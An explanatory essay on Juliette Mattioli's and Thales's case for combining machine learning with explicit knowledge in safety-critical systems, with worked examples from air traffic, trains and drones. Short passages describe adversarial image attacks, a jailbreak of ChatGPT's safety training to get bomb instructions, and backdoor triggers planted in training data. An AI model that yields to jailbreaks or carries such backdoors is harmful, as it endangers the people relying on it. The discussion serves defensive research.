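# Juliette Mattioli's case for hybrid AI in critical systems

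## Who is Juliette Mattioli, and why does she say machine learning alone is not enough?

Juliette Mattioli is a mathematician and senior expert in artificial intelligence at Thales, the French defence and aerospace group. She argues that engineers should not rely on machine learning alone for systems whose failure can kill people or wreck a mission, but should combine it with knowledge that people have written down, such as rules, logic and physical equations. This combination is called hybrid AI. Mattioli has made her case in her own talks, in papers with co-authors from other organisations, and in documents that Thales publishes under its own name.

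Mattioli began as a secondary-school mathematics teacher in 1982. According to ActuIA's *Juliette Mattioli*, a profile in a French AI magazine, she started a thesis in 1990 in the research laboratory of Thomson-CSF, the electronics company that later became Thales. She received her doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Paris IX Dauphine in 1993. Team Digitale's *Juliette Mattioli* (2017) says the thesis dealt mainly with a system for matching patterns in images, which used both mathematical morphology and neural networks. That combination counts as hybrid AI under the broad definition Thales now uses. Mathematical morphology studies a shape by sliding a small template across it and recording where the template fits, while neural networks learn from examples. Her system used transformations of shape that give the same result when an object moves, turns or changes size, so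 a network did not have to learn to ignore those changes from a great many pictures.

Her later work was mostly in decision support, optimisation and combining information from different sources. She became head of research laboratories at Thales in 2001, moved to the technical directorate in 2010 and became the group's senior expert in AI in 2017. Since 2019, according to Thales' *Juliette Mattioli*, she has also been president of the Data Science & AI Hub at Systematic Paris-Region, a French industry and research cluster. Systematic Paris-Region's *Data Science & AI Hub* lists hybrid AI first among seven research priorities, ahead of trusted AI and learning algorithms.

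### Critical systems, data-driven AI and symbolic AI

Thales (2024), a position paper whose French text is dated November 2024, defines a critical system as one whose failure can cause severe environmental harm, major material damage, serious injury or death. Its examples include aviation, medical devices, nuclear power and bank payments. The paper lists no authors, but Thales' *It is vital that humans remain at the centre*, an interview from early 2025, identifies Mattioli as one of them. Mattioli (2021) had used a slightly wider definition in *IA de confiance*, the slides for a talk on 7 October 2021. There she counted a system as critical if its failure could hurt people, make a mission fail or ruin the business that depends on it. A clear example is the software that keeps aircraft apart as they approach an airport.

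Data-driven AI infers its model from examples. To build an obstacle detector for a driverless train, engineers collect many labelled images of clear and blocked track, then train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network can then classify new images, even though no one has written down what an obstacle is. Thales also calls data-driven AI "connectionist AI", after the connections between the units of a neural network.

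Symbolic AI uses knowledge that experts have stated in advance. A maintenance program might include the rule that a mechanic should inspect the pump if oil temperature rises while oil pressure falls. An engineer who doubts the program's advice can trace it to the rule that produced it. Simple programs of this kind are already in service in certified systems, according to Thales' white paper *Maîtriser l’IA de confiance* (2026), which lists Mattioli first among its six authors.

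### The argument

Mattioli began her 2021 talk by comparing consumer AI with AI for critical systems. Consumer AI uses open and personal data, runs mainly in the cloud, and predicts what customers will do or powers assistants and games. AI for critical systems uses sensitive data and critical sensors, may have to run on board a vehicle, and needs certified cyber-protection of the highest grade. Besides predicting, it has to optimise, plan and support decisions.

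That difference in goals matters most for her case, because she matched different tasks to different techniques. In her transport examples, machine learning detects obstacles and spots anomalies in equipment data, while constraint solving, path planning and similar methods resolve conflicts between aircraft trajectories, schedule trains and route taxiing planes. Consumer and critical AI have since become less distinct. By November 2024, Thales was running more than a hundred experiments with generative AI, the technology behind consumer assistants, and one of its projects aimed to bring language models into command and control.

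Besides the 2021 talk and the position paper, two other documents carry the argument. One is a 2024 talk on defence, Mattioli, in *Quels enjeux technologiques pour une IA de défense ?*, which like the earlier talk is hers alone, although on company slides. The other is a paper for SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety held in February 2022: Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*. Her co-authors were Gabriel Pedroza of the French research body CEA, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of the car-parts maker Valeo and Bertrand Leroy of Renault. Taken together, the four documents yield this argument:

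1. The makers of a critical system must show that it is valid, explainable, secure and responsible before it can enter service. (Mattioli, October 2021; Thales with Mattioli, November 2024.)
2. Data-driven AI often lacks transparency and robustness, and it consumes a great deal of data and energy. (Thales with Mattioli, November 2024; on data alone, Mattioli, 2024.)
3. Symbolic AI is not always robust when the facts are uncertain. (Thales with Mattioli, November 2024.)
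4. Much of what a critical system needs to take into account already exists outside the training data, in physical models, in rules and in ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. (Thales with Mattioli, November 2024; on operational knowledge, Mattioli, 2024.)
5. Engineers should therefore build such systems by combining learning with explicit knowledge, so that each makes up for the weakness of the other. (Mattioli, Pedroza, Khalfaoui and Leroy, February 2022; Thales with Mattioli, November 2024.)

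Validity is the most exacting of the four required properties. By Mattioli's definition, a valid system does what it is meant to do, does all of it, and does nothing else. Tests can give good evidence that a detector finds the obstacles in a set of images, but much weaker evidence that it will never brake for a shadow, because "nothing else" applies to every input the system could receive. An engineer can go through the cases for a system with twenty rules, but nobody can do so for a network that takes in millions of pixels.

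Of the other properties, explainability means giving justifications that a person can understand and that suit the context. In the 2025 interview, Mattioli gives the example of a digital co-pilot that recommends a manoeuvre. The pilot has to understand the reason quickly enough to decide whether to follow the advice. Security covers resistance to decoys and cyberattacks, and responsibility means compliance with law and ethics. In her 2024 talk, she keeps all four properties and adds reliability and data governance.

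There is solid evidence that learned models are fragile, some of it from Thales. The company's own team of friendly hackers altered an image's pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, and Thales reports that they could choose the resulting error, such as making a recognition system mistake a tank for an ambulance. Defence also lacks labelled examples that engineers are free to share, although it has plenty of raw signals. A radar can produce terabytes an hour, and an electronic warfare system petabytes. In her 2024 talk, Mattioli added that threats and military doctrine change, so models need retraining, and must be validated again each time.

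Some of these problems have possible remedies within machine learning, so they don't lead directly to symbolic AI. For scarce data, the position paper lists several, such as adapting a model already trained on a similar task. For attacks, it lists training on deliberately deceptive inputs. Mattioli has also worked on improving machine learning itself. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) reviews the whole engineering process for trustworthy machine learning, from specifying the domain of use to deployment. She clearly wants to keep machine learning. But if better engineering alone could bring learned models up to the required standard, the hybrid approach would be only one option among several, which is weaker than her conclusion. Her case therefore depends mainly on the premise about validity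 and explanation, where more data and better training help least.

Sensor data is difficult for symbolic AI because a rule needs a definite fact to act on, and sensor readings are noisy and partial. The phrase "not always robust" is fair, since Mattioli's 2021 slides also list established techniques for reasoning with uncertainty, such as fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. The 2026 white paper adds that advanced reasoning engines and many-layered ontologies often behave in non-linear ways and, much like learned models, need a new framework for qualification. A large system can therefore be hard to approve even when its knowledge is written down.

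The 2022 workshop paper *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms* describes a gap between experimental AI and AI that an authority could certify. It attributes part of this gap to a conflict between the heuristics of AI and the determinism that safety engineering requires. According to the abstract, research has strayed from knowledge-driven approaches toward data-driven ones. The paper proposes using hybrid approaches, which couple the two more closely, to strengthen knowledge engineering. This is the work of drawing out what experts know and putting it in a form that a program can use. The paper also proposes describing connectionist, symbolic and hybrid methods within one conceptual scheme and recording the essential traits of each as knowledge.

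The abstract describes the drift towards data without a count of papers or projects, but few people who followed AI in those years would dispute it. The drift was not necessarily a mistake, since researchers may have left knowledge engineering because learning worked better on the problems they cared about. The authors can fairly reply that those problems rarely required approval from a certification authority. Accuracy is only one of the two dozen engineering challenges for critical systems that Mattioli and colleagues listed on their workshop poster. Others include traceability, provability and auditability.

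The last step of the argument also has a gap. Even if each approach has something the other lacks, combining them may produce a system with both weaknesses instead of both strengths, depending on how engineers join the parts. For example, if a network mistakes a tank for an ambulance and passes that error to a rule engine, the engine will draw the wrong conclusion even if its logic is flawless.

### Is connectionist AI bad at complex problems?

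The position paper also claims that connectionist AI suits perception but is less effective for solving complex problems. The French version is blunter, describing it as little suited to such problems. Both versions explicitly include deep learning and large language models in this category. Yet both also quote David Sadek, Thales's vice-president for AI research, as saying that "connectionist AI was, until recently, AI of the senses", and his "until recently" partly concedes that it can now do more than perception.

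As a general statement, the claim no longer holds. On 24 November 2026, Beijing time, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own less than four hours later. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For larger tables, both quantities still add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those signs allow a fast method of calculation. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such method, so that the number of additions and multiplications it requires eventually outgrows any polynomial in the size of the table. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that are easy to compute in this sense, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

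For more than forty years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an *m*-by-*m* table takes more than about *m*² log *m* steps, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The new proofs show that no polynomial in *m* can bound the number of steps. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, written for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the first proof and wrote the paper. OpenAI also had results that can't be classed as perception. In September it had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in the autumn it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles.

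A defender of the position paper could answer that its claim was about operational problems, such as planning a mission under changing constraints. That reply has some force, because a theorem has an exact statement and no sensor noise, and a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts. An air traffic system has to get every answer right in the time available. So the proofs show that learned models can solve very hard problems, but not how reliably they would solve an air traffic controller's problems.

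The use of Lean, however, gives Mattioli's case some support. Both companies released versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 for proving code correct. Lean is symbolic AI in the position paper's sense, since it starts from axioms and accepts only what follows from them by explicit rules. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, and Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels that can repeat the check. Claude translated its argument into 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's version runs to 440,000. By 张's account, the model made the discovery. Lean's check gives people a reason to believe the result even if they don't understand how the model reached it.

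This is close to what Mattioli wants for critical systems, and mathematicians have begun to act on it. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished. The results therefore undercut the idea that neural networks cannot handle complex problems, but support the idea that a network's output needs an explicit check. Mattioli's argument does not depend on the first idea, because its premises concern what an engineer can show about learned models rather than what those models can solve.

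But this support has limits that affect the properties Mattioli requires. Lean can establish that a proof proves the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this is the theorem the author had in mind. A reader of Fortnow's blog pointed out how easily a definition can go wrong. In Mattioli's terms, a checker can secure validity only relative to a specification, which people still have to get right. That is manageable for a theorem, but no one has a definition of "obstacle on the track" in terms of pixels that Lean could use.

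Ordinary software lies somewhere in between. The Lean project describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input within the size limit. No test suite can give that guarantee. But the theorem would also hold for a program that left every file the same length, so it covers only part of what a compressor is for, while Mattioli's definition requires all of it.

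Explainability suffers most, because no pilot or mathematician can take in 73,000 lines of formal proof as a reason. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) reported that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent several weeks doing little but trying to understand OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, working with some of the leading experts on the problem. Thales tends to list explainability and assurance together among the benefits of explicit knowledge. The maintenance program's rule about oil pressure provides both, because the rule that justifies the advice also explains it. A very long formal proof can provide assurance without an explanation that people can follow, so an engineer who needs both will have to obtain them separately.

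## What counts as hybrid AI, and how do its parts work together?

Thales's position paper states that hybrid AI "can be broadly defined as an integration of two distinct approaches", including approaches that draw on mathematics or physics. Its examples go well beyond a neural network joined to a set of rules. A language model that writes proofs and a Lean kernel that checks them form a hybrid system under this definition, as do a chatbot and a search engine.

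One example is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that scored well. The paper apparently counts this as hybrid because the learner may also draw on human feedback or a simulator. A flight simulator contains explicit knowledge in its equations of motion, but a person who picks the better of two answers contributes something much less explicit. The paper also includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input. Its last example is ReACT, short for "reasoning and acting", in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as calling a tool.

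Thales has not kept to this wide definition. A diagram in the same position paper defines hybrid AI as "Data-driven + Symbolic AI". Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), the English version of the white paper by Mattioli and five colleagues, describes it as machine learning combined with symbolic AI. There, physical equations are knowledge that engineers can supply to the learning at chosen "integration points". A footnote in the French version lists hybrid, generative and agentic AI as separate kinds, whereas the wide definition would count every agent with a search tool as hybrid.

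acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, hosts a platform of AI experts that separated a narrow sense from a broad one in December 2023. According to acatech's *Hybrid AI*, the narrow sense joins machine learning to symbolic AI, and the result is neuro-symbolic when the learner is a neural network. The broad sense covers any machine learning that makes use of knowledge people already had. What separates them is whether the explicit part can reason. An ontology with an inference program draws conclusions of its own, so it meets the narrow definition. A physical equation used in training draws none, so it meets only the broad one. Not everyone puts the boundary there: Attoresi, in *Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence*, an article for the EU's data protection supervisor, gives an equation as an example of the symbolic.

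Other definitions are wider still. *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* requires only two or more AI subsystems, and its examples include a wind-turbine monitor that combines neural networks with a statistical clustering model. Both parts learn from data, so the monitor need not contain any written knowledge. van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, complained that the literature uses "hybrid systems" "rather nebulously". Their definition is precise but broad. They list a few elementary operations, such as training a model on data or deducing a conclusion from an ontology, and count any combination as hybrid except plain machine learning and plain knowledge representation.

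### Does the broad definition include too much?

Most current AI agents pair a language model with tools such as web search or code execution, so nearly all of them are hybrid under the position paper's definition. Advice to build critical systems with hybrid AI would then rule out very little, and would still allow the opaque models that Mattioli warns against. Even ChatGPT as first released would qualify, since its makers had used reinforcement learning with human feedback to steer its answers. Yet Thales reports that its own hackers got past ChatGPT's safety training and obtained instructions for making a bomb from household products.

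The broad definition of hybrid AI marks out a field of research, but the case for using it in critical systems depends on what the explicit knowledge does in a particular design. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view in *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*. They don't count retrieval or agents as neuro-symbolic by default, but look for explicit symbolic components, constraints or reasoning. If a maintenance assistant retrieves a page of the manual, the language model has the right rule in its input but can still write advice that contradicts it. A separate program can help enforce the rule by checking the advice against it and blocking any that conflicts.

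This reply works, but it changes the recommendation from using hybrid AI to something closer to giving explicit knowledge definite control over what the learned part can do. Whether a system meets that standard depends on whether engineers put the knowledge in the training, in a check on the output, or in a reasoning program that takes over after perception.

### Knowledge in the training

Suppose engineers want to know how a hot component cools after an engine stops, but have only a few temperature readings. They do have a law of physics, which states that an object cools in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings:

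dT/dt = −k(T − T_env)

Here T is the object's temperature, T_env is the temperature around it, and k is a constant that sets how fast it cools. A physics-informed neural network learns from the readings and the law together. It takes a time as its input and produces a temperature. Training aims to make a total error, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_data + λ·L_physics

L_data measures how far the network's temperatures are from the readings, usually as an average of squared differences. To obtain L_physics, the training program picks many other times, including times with no reading, and calculates the slope of the network's curve at each one. It then computes how far that slope departs from the law. This departure is the residual:

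r = dT/dt + k(T − T_env)

If the curve obeys the law at that time, r is zero. Suppose the network predicts a temperature of 60°C where the surroundings are at 20°C, and k is 0.1 per minute. The law requires a slope of −0.1 × 40, or −4 degrees a minute. If the network's curve has a slope of −3, the residual r is −3 + 4 = 1 degree a minute, which means that the predicted cooling is too slow. L_physics is the average of the squared residuals, and the weight λ sets how much they count relative to errors on the readings. The trained network gives a temperature for any time, including times between the readings. The main attraction of this method when measurements are scarce is that the law makes up for some of the missing data.

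The physics term is a penalty, so it discourages violations of the law without forbidding them. In an invented example, one version of the network follows some noisy readings closely and has a data loss of 0.2 and a physics loss of 1. A second version obeys the law exactly and has a data loss of 0.5 and a physics loss of 0. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 0.5, and training favours the first version, even though it breaks the law. If λ is 1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.5, and training favours the second. A larger λ penalises violations more heavily, but the program still computes them only at the times it has picked. After training, the network normally runs without calculating the residual.

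Thales describes these networks in stricter terms, as learning "while adhering to the laws of physics", with equations that limit the solutions a network can reach. That description is too strong for networks trained with the usual penalty. Engineers can build some conditions into a network so that they always hold. For example, if the output is T₀ + t·N(t), where N is the learned part, the temperature at time zero is T₀ whatever the network has learned. It is much harder to build in a whole differential equation of the kind the position paper mentions, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

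The method also fails if the law is wrong for the situation. If a fan starts after ten minutes, k changes, and a penalty based on the old value will pull the curve away from the true temperatures. According to Computer Weekly's *Thales*, the company's chief scientist, Marko Erman, has claimed that established knowledge such as physics gives a system causality, whereas data alone gives correlation. The cooling law does describe a cause, but it helps a network only where the law applies and training has reduced the residual.

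The same arrangement works for knowledge other than physics. Bougzime and colleagues give the general form, in which the second term penalises violations of any symbolic rule. Van Bekkum and colleagues group this method with other ways of guiding a learner by prior knowledge. An earlier survey had already collected more than a hundred systems of this kind. Some of them use safety rules to keep a reinforcement learner from trying forbidden actions while it explores.

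### A learned proposal and an explicit check

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, with some local variations. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than this, a controller must find a new path for one of them that doesn't create a conflict with a third. Thales already sells a program that uses classical algorithms to look for solutions in the background. The program lacks the computing power to examine every option, so it may miss some, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation*.

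Andrei Purica, chief data scientist at Thales's air traffic business, described a hybrid version at a conference in Paris in November 2024. After a certified detection system finds a conflict, a neural network rates possible ways to resolve it against a cost function, which can include route length, carbon emissions and condensation trails. The network may favour one heading or a range of angles. The classical tool then concentrates its search there and gives the controller a validated solution to accept or refuse.

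Thales trained the network by reinforcement learning on traffic scenarios lasting 20 to 30 minutes. After 20 million clearances (controllers' instructions to aircraft), it solved 99% of the problems and shortened the average flight path. Controllers who tried the learned part found it acceptable, sometimes comparable to a novice and sometimes better. Purica said 99% "is not enough" because it would leave ten conflicts in every thousand unsolved. Thales expected that such a system might enter service around 2030.

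In this example, which uses invented figures, two aircraft at the same height are converging and a third is nearby. A network scores four manoeuvres for efficiency. A checker then projects each path forward and rejects any that would bring another aircraft within 5 nautical miles while the height difference is under 1,000 feet. The climb in the table finishes before the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other.

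| Manoeuvre | Network's score | Closest approach to any aircraft | Height difference then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right 10° | 0.92 | 4.2 miles | 0 ft | Rejected |
| Turn left 15° | 0.85 | 3.8 miles (third aircraft) | 0 ft | Rejected |
| Climb 1,000 ft | 0.70 | 2.5 miles | 1,000 ft | Accepted |
| Turn right 25° | 0.55 | 7.5 miles | 0 ft | Accepted |

The controller receives the climb as the best remaining option. If the network had ranked the four options in the opposite order, the checker would still have rejected the same two. A poor ranking can waste time or fuel, but a correct checker will still reject any unsafe manoeuvre.

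The design can still fail. If all four options are unsafe, the checker leaves the controller with no options and the conflict unresolved. The checker can't add a good manoeuvre that the network left out, although a classical tool that widens its search might find one. The checker also depends on its inputs, so an aircraft may not follow the approved path if the wind differs from the forecast or a pilot turns late.

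On Thales's UAS100 surveillance drone, a neural network follows a car by producing a new direction and turning radius every second. A second, more dependable computer checks the resulting path against the drone's performance limits and a database of obstacles, and rejects any path that would exceed those limits or hit an obstacle. It also stores contingency paths for ending the flight safely when no other option is acceptable. Baptiste Lefevre, who leads the technical work on autonomy at Thales Avionics, put the integrity of an AI system below 99%, whereas the probability of a catastrophic failure should be one in ten million or lower. The second computer has to make up the difference, but it can't protect the drone from a new crane that is missing from its database.

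Checking proposed solutions can be just as useful when they don't come from a neural network. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, outline an agent that uses rules to propose solutions. Rule-based systems are transparent but rarely check safety under uncertainty, so the agent tests its proposals in a simulation that includes random variation. Their design suggests that much of the safety benefit comes from the check, and that learning mainly helps to find better options faster.

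### Learned perception and explicit rules

In the air traffic design, the explicit part can reject what the network proposes. An explicit part has much less power over a network that supplies its facts, as in a robot that van Bekkum and colleagues describe. One neural network detects objects in the robot's camera image, and another follows them through the video. An expert has written an ontology of the robot's world. The system combines the tracked objects with the ontology to work out what is likely to happen next, and then chooses an action.

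A driverless train could work in a similar way. In an invented example, its camera captures an image of a rock on the track. The network gives a probability of 0.55 that the object is a plastic bag and 0.40 that it is a rock, and passes on only the more likely label. The ontology classes plastic bags as light debris and rocks as solid obstacles. Under the system's rules, the train must brake for solid obstacles but may run over light debris. The output is therefore an instruction to continue.

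Every rule in that chain is correct, but the train still hits the rock. The record of the decision would also look faultless: the object is a bag, bags are light debris, and trains may run over light debris. The error occurred when an uncertain reading became a definite fact, and the rules had no access to the image that could have corrected it.

One remedy is for the network to pass on its probabilities. If a rule makes the train brake whenever the chance of a solid obstacle exceeds 5%, the train will brake at 0.40. But it will also make more unnecessary stops, and the rule won't help if the network gives the bag a probability of 0.99.

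Another is to use the rules to check the network's output. Bougzime and colleagues describe a car in which a network identifies road signs and a reasoning program compares them with the surroundings. If the network identifies a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, the program flags the conflict and makes the network process the scene again. This catches errors that don't fit the context. It would miss a 70 sign that the network read as 90 on a road where both limits are common. Mistaking the rock on the track for a plastic bag is the same sort of error, because a plastic bag there is plausible.

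### Where optimisation fits

Optimisation means finding the best option by some measure, often within limits. Both sides of hybrid AI use it. Training a neural network is optimisation, since the aim is to minimise the loss. An optimiser can also work on a problem that people have written out in full, with no training examples.

Suppose three aircraft could land at 0, 1 and 3 minutes, but the runway needs two minutes between landings. If they land in that order, at 0, 2 and 4 minutes, the total delay is two minutes. If the last two swap places, they land at 3 and 5 minutes and the total rises to four. A constraint solver searches possible schedules like these for the best one that satisfies every condition. These conditions are absolute, unlike the penalty in a physics-informed network, so the solver rejects a 90-second gap even if it would shorten the delay.

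In her 2021 talk, Mattioli treated this kind of work as engineering, broadly similar to machine learning. She set out one sequence of steps for building an algorithm, including formalising and modelling the problem, managing data and knowledge, and designing, implementing and evaluating the algorithm. She then mapped these steps onto two pipelines. The learning pipeline covers understanding and preparing the data, choosing a learning algorithm, and training, evaluating and deploying the model. The constraint-solving pipeline covers writing a formal specification, modelling the constraints, designing global constraints, heuristics and evaluation. A global constraint applies to many variables at once, such as a rule that no two aircraft may use the runway within two minutes of each other. Heuristics are rules of thumb about which possibilities to try first.

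Heuristics matter because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. Ten aircraft can land in more than 3.6 million different orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but they still need a starting point. A neural network can learn to choose one, as it does in Thales's air traffic design. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, also used a learned evaluation of positions to guide its search through possible moves.

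Both pipelines also share a weakness, because people have to describe the problem first and may leave something out. If the constraints omit the longer gap that a light aircraft needs behind a heavy one to avoid its turbulence, the solver will return a landing sequence that satisfies every written constraint and is still dangerous. A network trained on landings at an airport with no heavy aircraft could produce the same error.

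## Does hybrid AI deliver explainability, robustness and guarantees?

In the Thales white paper on the AI engineering lifecycle, Mattioli and her co-authors Patricia Besson, Fateh Kaakai, Michel Barreteau, Rémi Blanchette and Fabien Flacher explain how engineers can justify trust in an AI system. They organise the work around a W-shaped development process, citing a 2021 paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

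### The W-shaped cycle

Developers of conventional safety-critical software follow a V. They work down one side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing each piece against the requirement behind it. An inspector can ask why any line of code exists and get an answer. That doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody chose its millions of internal numbers to meet particular requirements. The W therefore puts another V in front of the usual one, to cover the learning. For the obstacle detector on a driverless train, the steps would be roughly these:

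1. Engineers set requirements for the detector and define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is meant to work. They derive the ODD from the train's intended use and also compare it with the data. If the line has tunnels and the images show none, the mismatch should come to light here.
2. They collect, label and clean the images, and check them against written requirements for data quality. They may add synthetic images of rare events.
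3. They choose a learning method, train the network and often compress it, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits.
4. They verify the trained model on the development computers. The tests cover its stability, its robustness and its performance on new data, and engineers also check how much of the ODD the tests have reached.
5. They turn the model into software or electronics for the computer on board the train.
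6. They run the test images again on that computer and add tests of memory, power consumption and worst-case running time.

The final step can expose faults that earlier tests could not. Suppose the network takes 40 milliseconds per image on a computing cluster but 900 on the train. At 30 metres a second, the train travels 27 metres before the detector produces a result, however accurate that result is.

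A hybrid system needs more work at almost every step. Engineers have to specify and organise a knowledge base alongside the dataset, and define where knowledge informs learning and where learning informs knowledge. They test the learned part with data and simulation, and use formal methods to check that the symbolic part is consistent, for example that no object counts as both light debris and a solid obstacle. Later they test the interface between the two parts, and might check what the rule engine does when the network produces a label that the ontology lacks.

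The white paper acknowledges that the method is unfinished. Complex symbolic systems need a new qualification framework, and testing how the learned and symbolic parts interact requires "innovative strategies", which the paper does not specify. Testing the parts separately can't replace testing them together. Suppose a network mislabels 100 of 10,000 test images and feeds its labels to a rule engine that engineers have proved consistent. If all 100 errors confuse plastic bags with paper ones, the train still behaves correctly. If all 100 are rocks labelled as bags, the train hits 100 rocks. The network's accuracy and the proof of the rule engine's consistency are the same in both cases.

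### Run-time assurance

Tests before release cover only the situations that someone thought of, so Mattioli and her co-authors add run-time assurance. During operation, a monitor checks that inputs stay within the ODD and that stated conditions still hold. If either check fails, it triggers a planned response, which can be an alert, a switch to a backup or a reduced level of function. The second computer on Thales's surveillance drone does this when it rejects paths that would hit a known obstacle. Mattioli and her co-authors expect run-time assurance to become more important as autonomy increases, "compensating for the limitations of a priori development assurance activities".

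Monitors also have limits. A monitor that checks for conditions outside the ODD may detect snow on a line where engineers planned only for dry weather, but a rock that the network labels as a bag on a clear day would not trigger it. The planned response also has to be safe, which is easier for a train that can stop than for an aircraft that can't.

Defence systems also need fast updates. An enemy can cover its tanks with vegetation overnight, and the white paper says that time and cost rule out repeating the whole W cycle for every update. It calls for industry and the approving authorities to work out how much assurance a user may trade for a faster update, and to report the resulting risk to whoever must accept it, such as military command. Explicit limits have an advantage here that the white paper doesn't spell out. A rule that forbids fire within a set distance of a hospital's coordinates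 needs no new validation when engineers retrain the tank detector.

### Explainability

*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, examined 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep neural networks. The studies date from January 2017 to June 2025, and the reviewers selected them from about 50,000 records.

In 79 of the studies, researchers extracted symbolic knowledge from a network after training it. For example, they might train a decision tree to imitate the network and present the tree as the explanation. If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, on the other 5% it explains an answer the network did not give. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different features. The network might recognise rocks by the gravel around them, while the tree uses their shape. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects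 what produced the output, and Stan and colleagues list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

Another 71 studies put knowledge into the training, as physics-informed networks do, usually to improve robustness and reduce constraint violations. Neither improvement makes the trained network easier to understand. The remaining 123 studies built hybrids that include symbolic reasoning, and these come closest to what Mattioli has in mind. These studies report reasoning that a person can trace.

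But a trace covers only the symbolic part of the system. The record of the train that ran over the rock doesn't show why the network classified the rock as a bag, which is what an investigator would most want to know. The air traffic checker's trace explains more because its facts come from measured positions rather than a network's interpretation of an image. "Rejected because it passes 4.2 miles from another aircraft" fully explains the rejection, though not why the network proposed that turn.

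It is also unclear how much such explanations help the people who receive them. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects and very uneven evaluation methods. Mattioli's own test is whether a pilot can grasp the reason in time to act, and checking that requires experiments with pilots. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's latest concept paper on AI distinguishes operational explainability, which means giving the user the right information at the right moment, from development explainability, which serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. A long chain of inferences through an ontology could be excellent for an investigator but too long for a pilot to use in flight.

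### Robustness

Several recent experiments measured whether hybrids withstand disturbance better than purely learned systems. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) contains one of the fairer comparisons. The systems received several images at once and had to combine what the images showed. The purely neural model learned both to recognise the images and to combine the results, whereas the hybrid learned only to recognise them and combined the results with a symbolic operation. With three images, the two were almost equally accurate, but deliberate attacks succeeded about three times as often against the neural model.

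The researchers suggest that the hybrid's advantage may be greatest when there are many possible combinations or the data are unbalanced. That makes sense because three images that can each show any of ten things allow 1,000 combinations, and a network has to learn from examples what is already built into the symbolic operation.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tested a hybrid called LINC, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a theorem prover, Prover9, works out the answer. The researchers altered the problems to see whether accuracy changed. LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5% with every model they tried, while that of the purely neural methods generally changed by more than 10%. But the neural methods were usually more accurate on both the original and altered problems,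 so LINC's stability doesn't make it an obvious choice for a critical task. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from 2024 families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what either method would achieve now.

In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the network makes a chosen mistake whenever it sees a trigger, such as a small sticker. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tested this on hybrids in four reasoning tasks. The symbolic layer could reject the attacker's answer if it broke the rules of the task, but the attack still worked if the answer was consistent with them. The protection came from the rules, since the network had learned the trigger in both cases. An attacker who knows the rules can therefore pick a target that satisfies them.

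The choice of network can also affect a hybrid's robustness. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared two kinds of hybrid on four sets of images. One kind trained a network together with a symbolic program, while the other prompted Google's general-purpose model Gemini to recognise the symbols and passed its answers to a program. Adding 3% random noise to the images reduced the accuracy of the specially trained hybrids much more than that of the Gemini hybrids. Some of the specially trained hybrids had apparently memorised quirks of their datasets, since they gave the "correct" label even for symbols that were truly ambiguous.

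On this evidence, explicit reasoning makes the reasoning step more robust and sometimes catches perception errors that break a rule, but it does not make perception more robust. All four experiments used benchmark tasks, so the threefold difference does not show how much an aircraft or a train would gain.

### Guarantees

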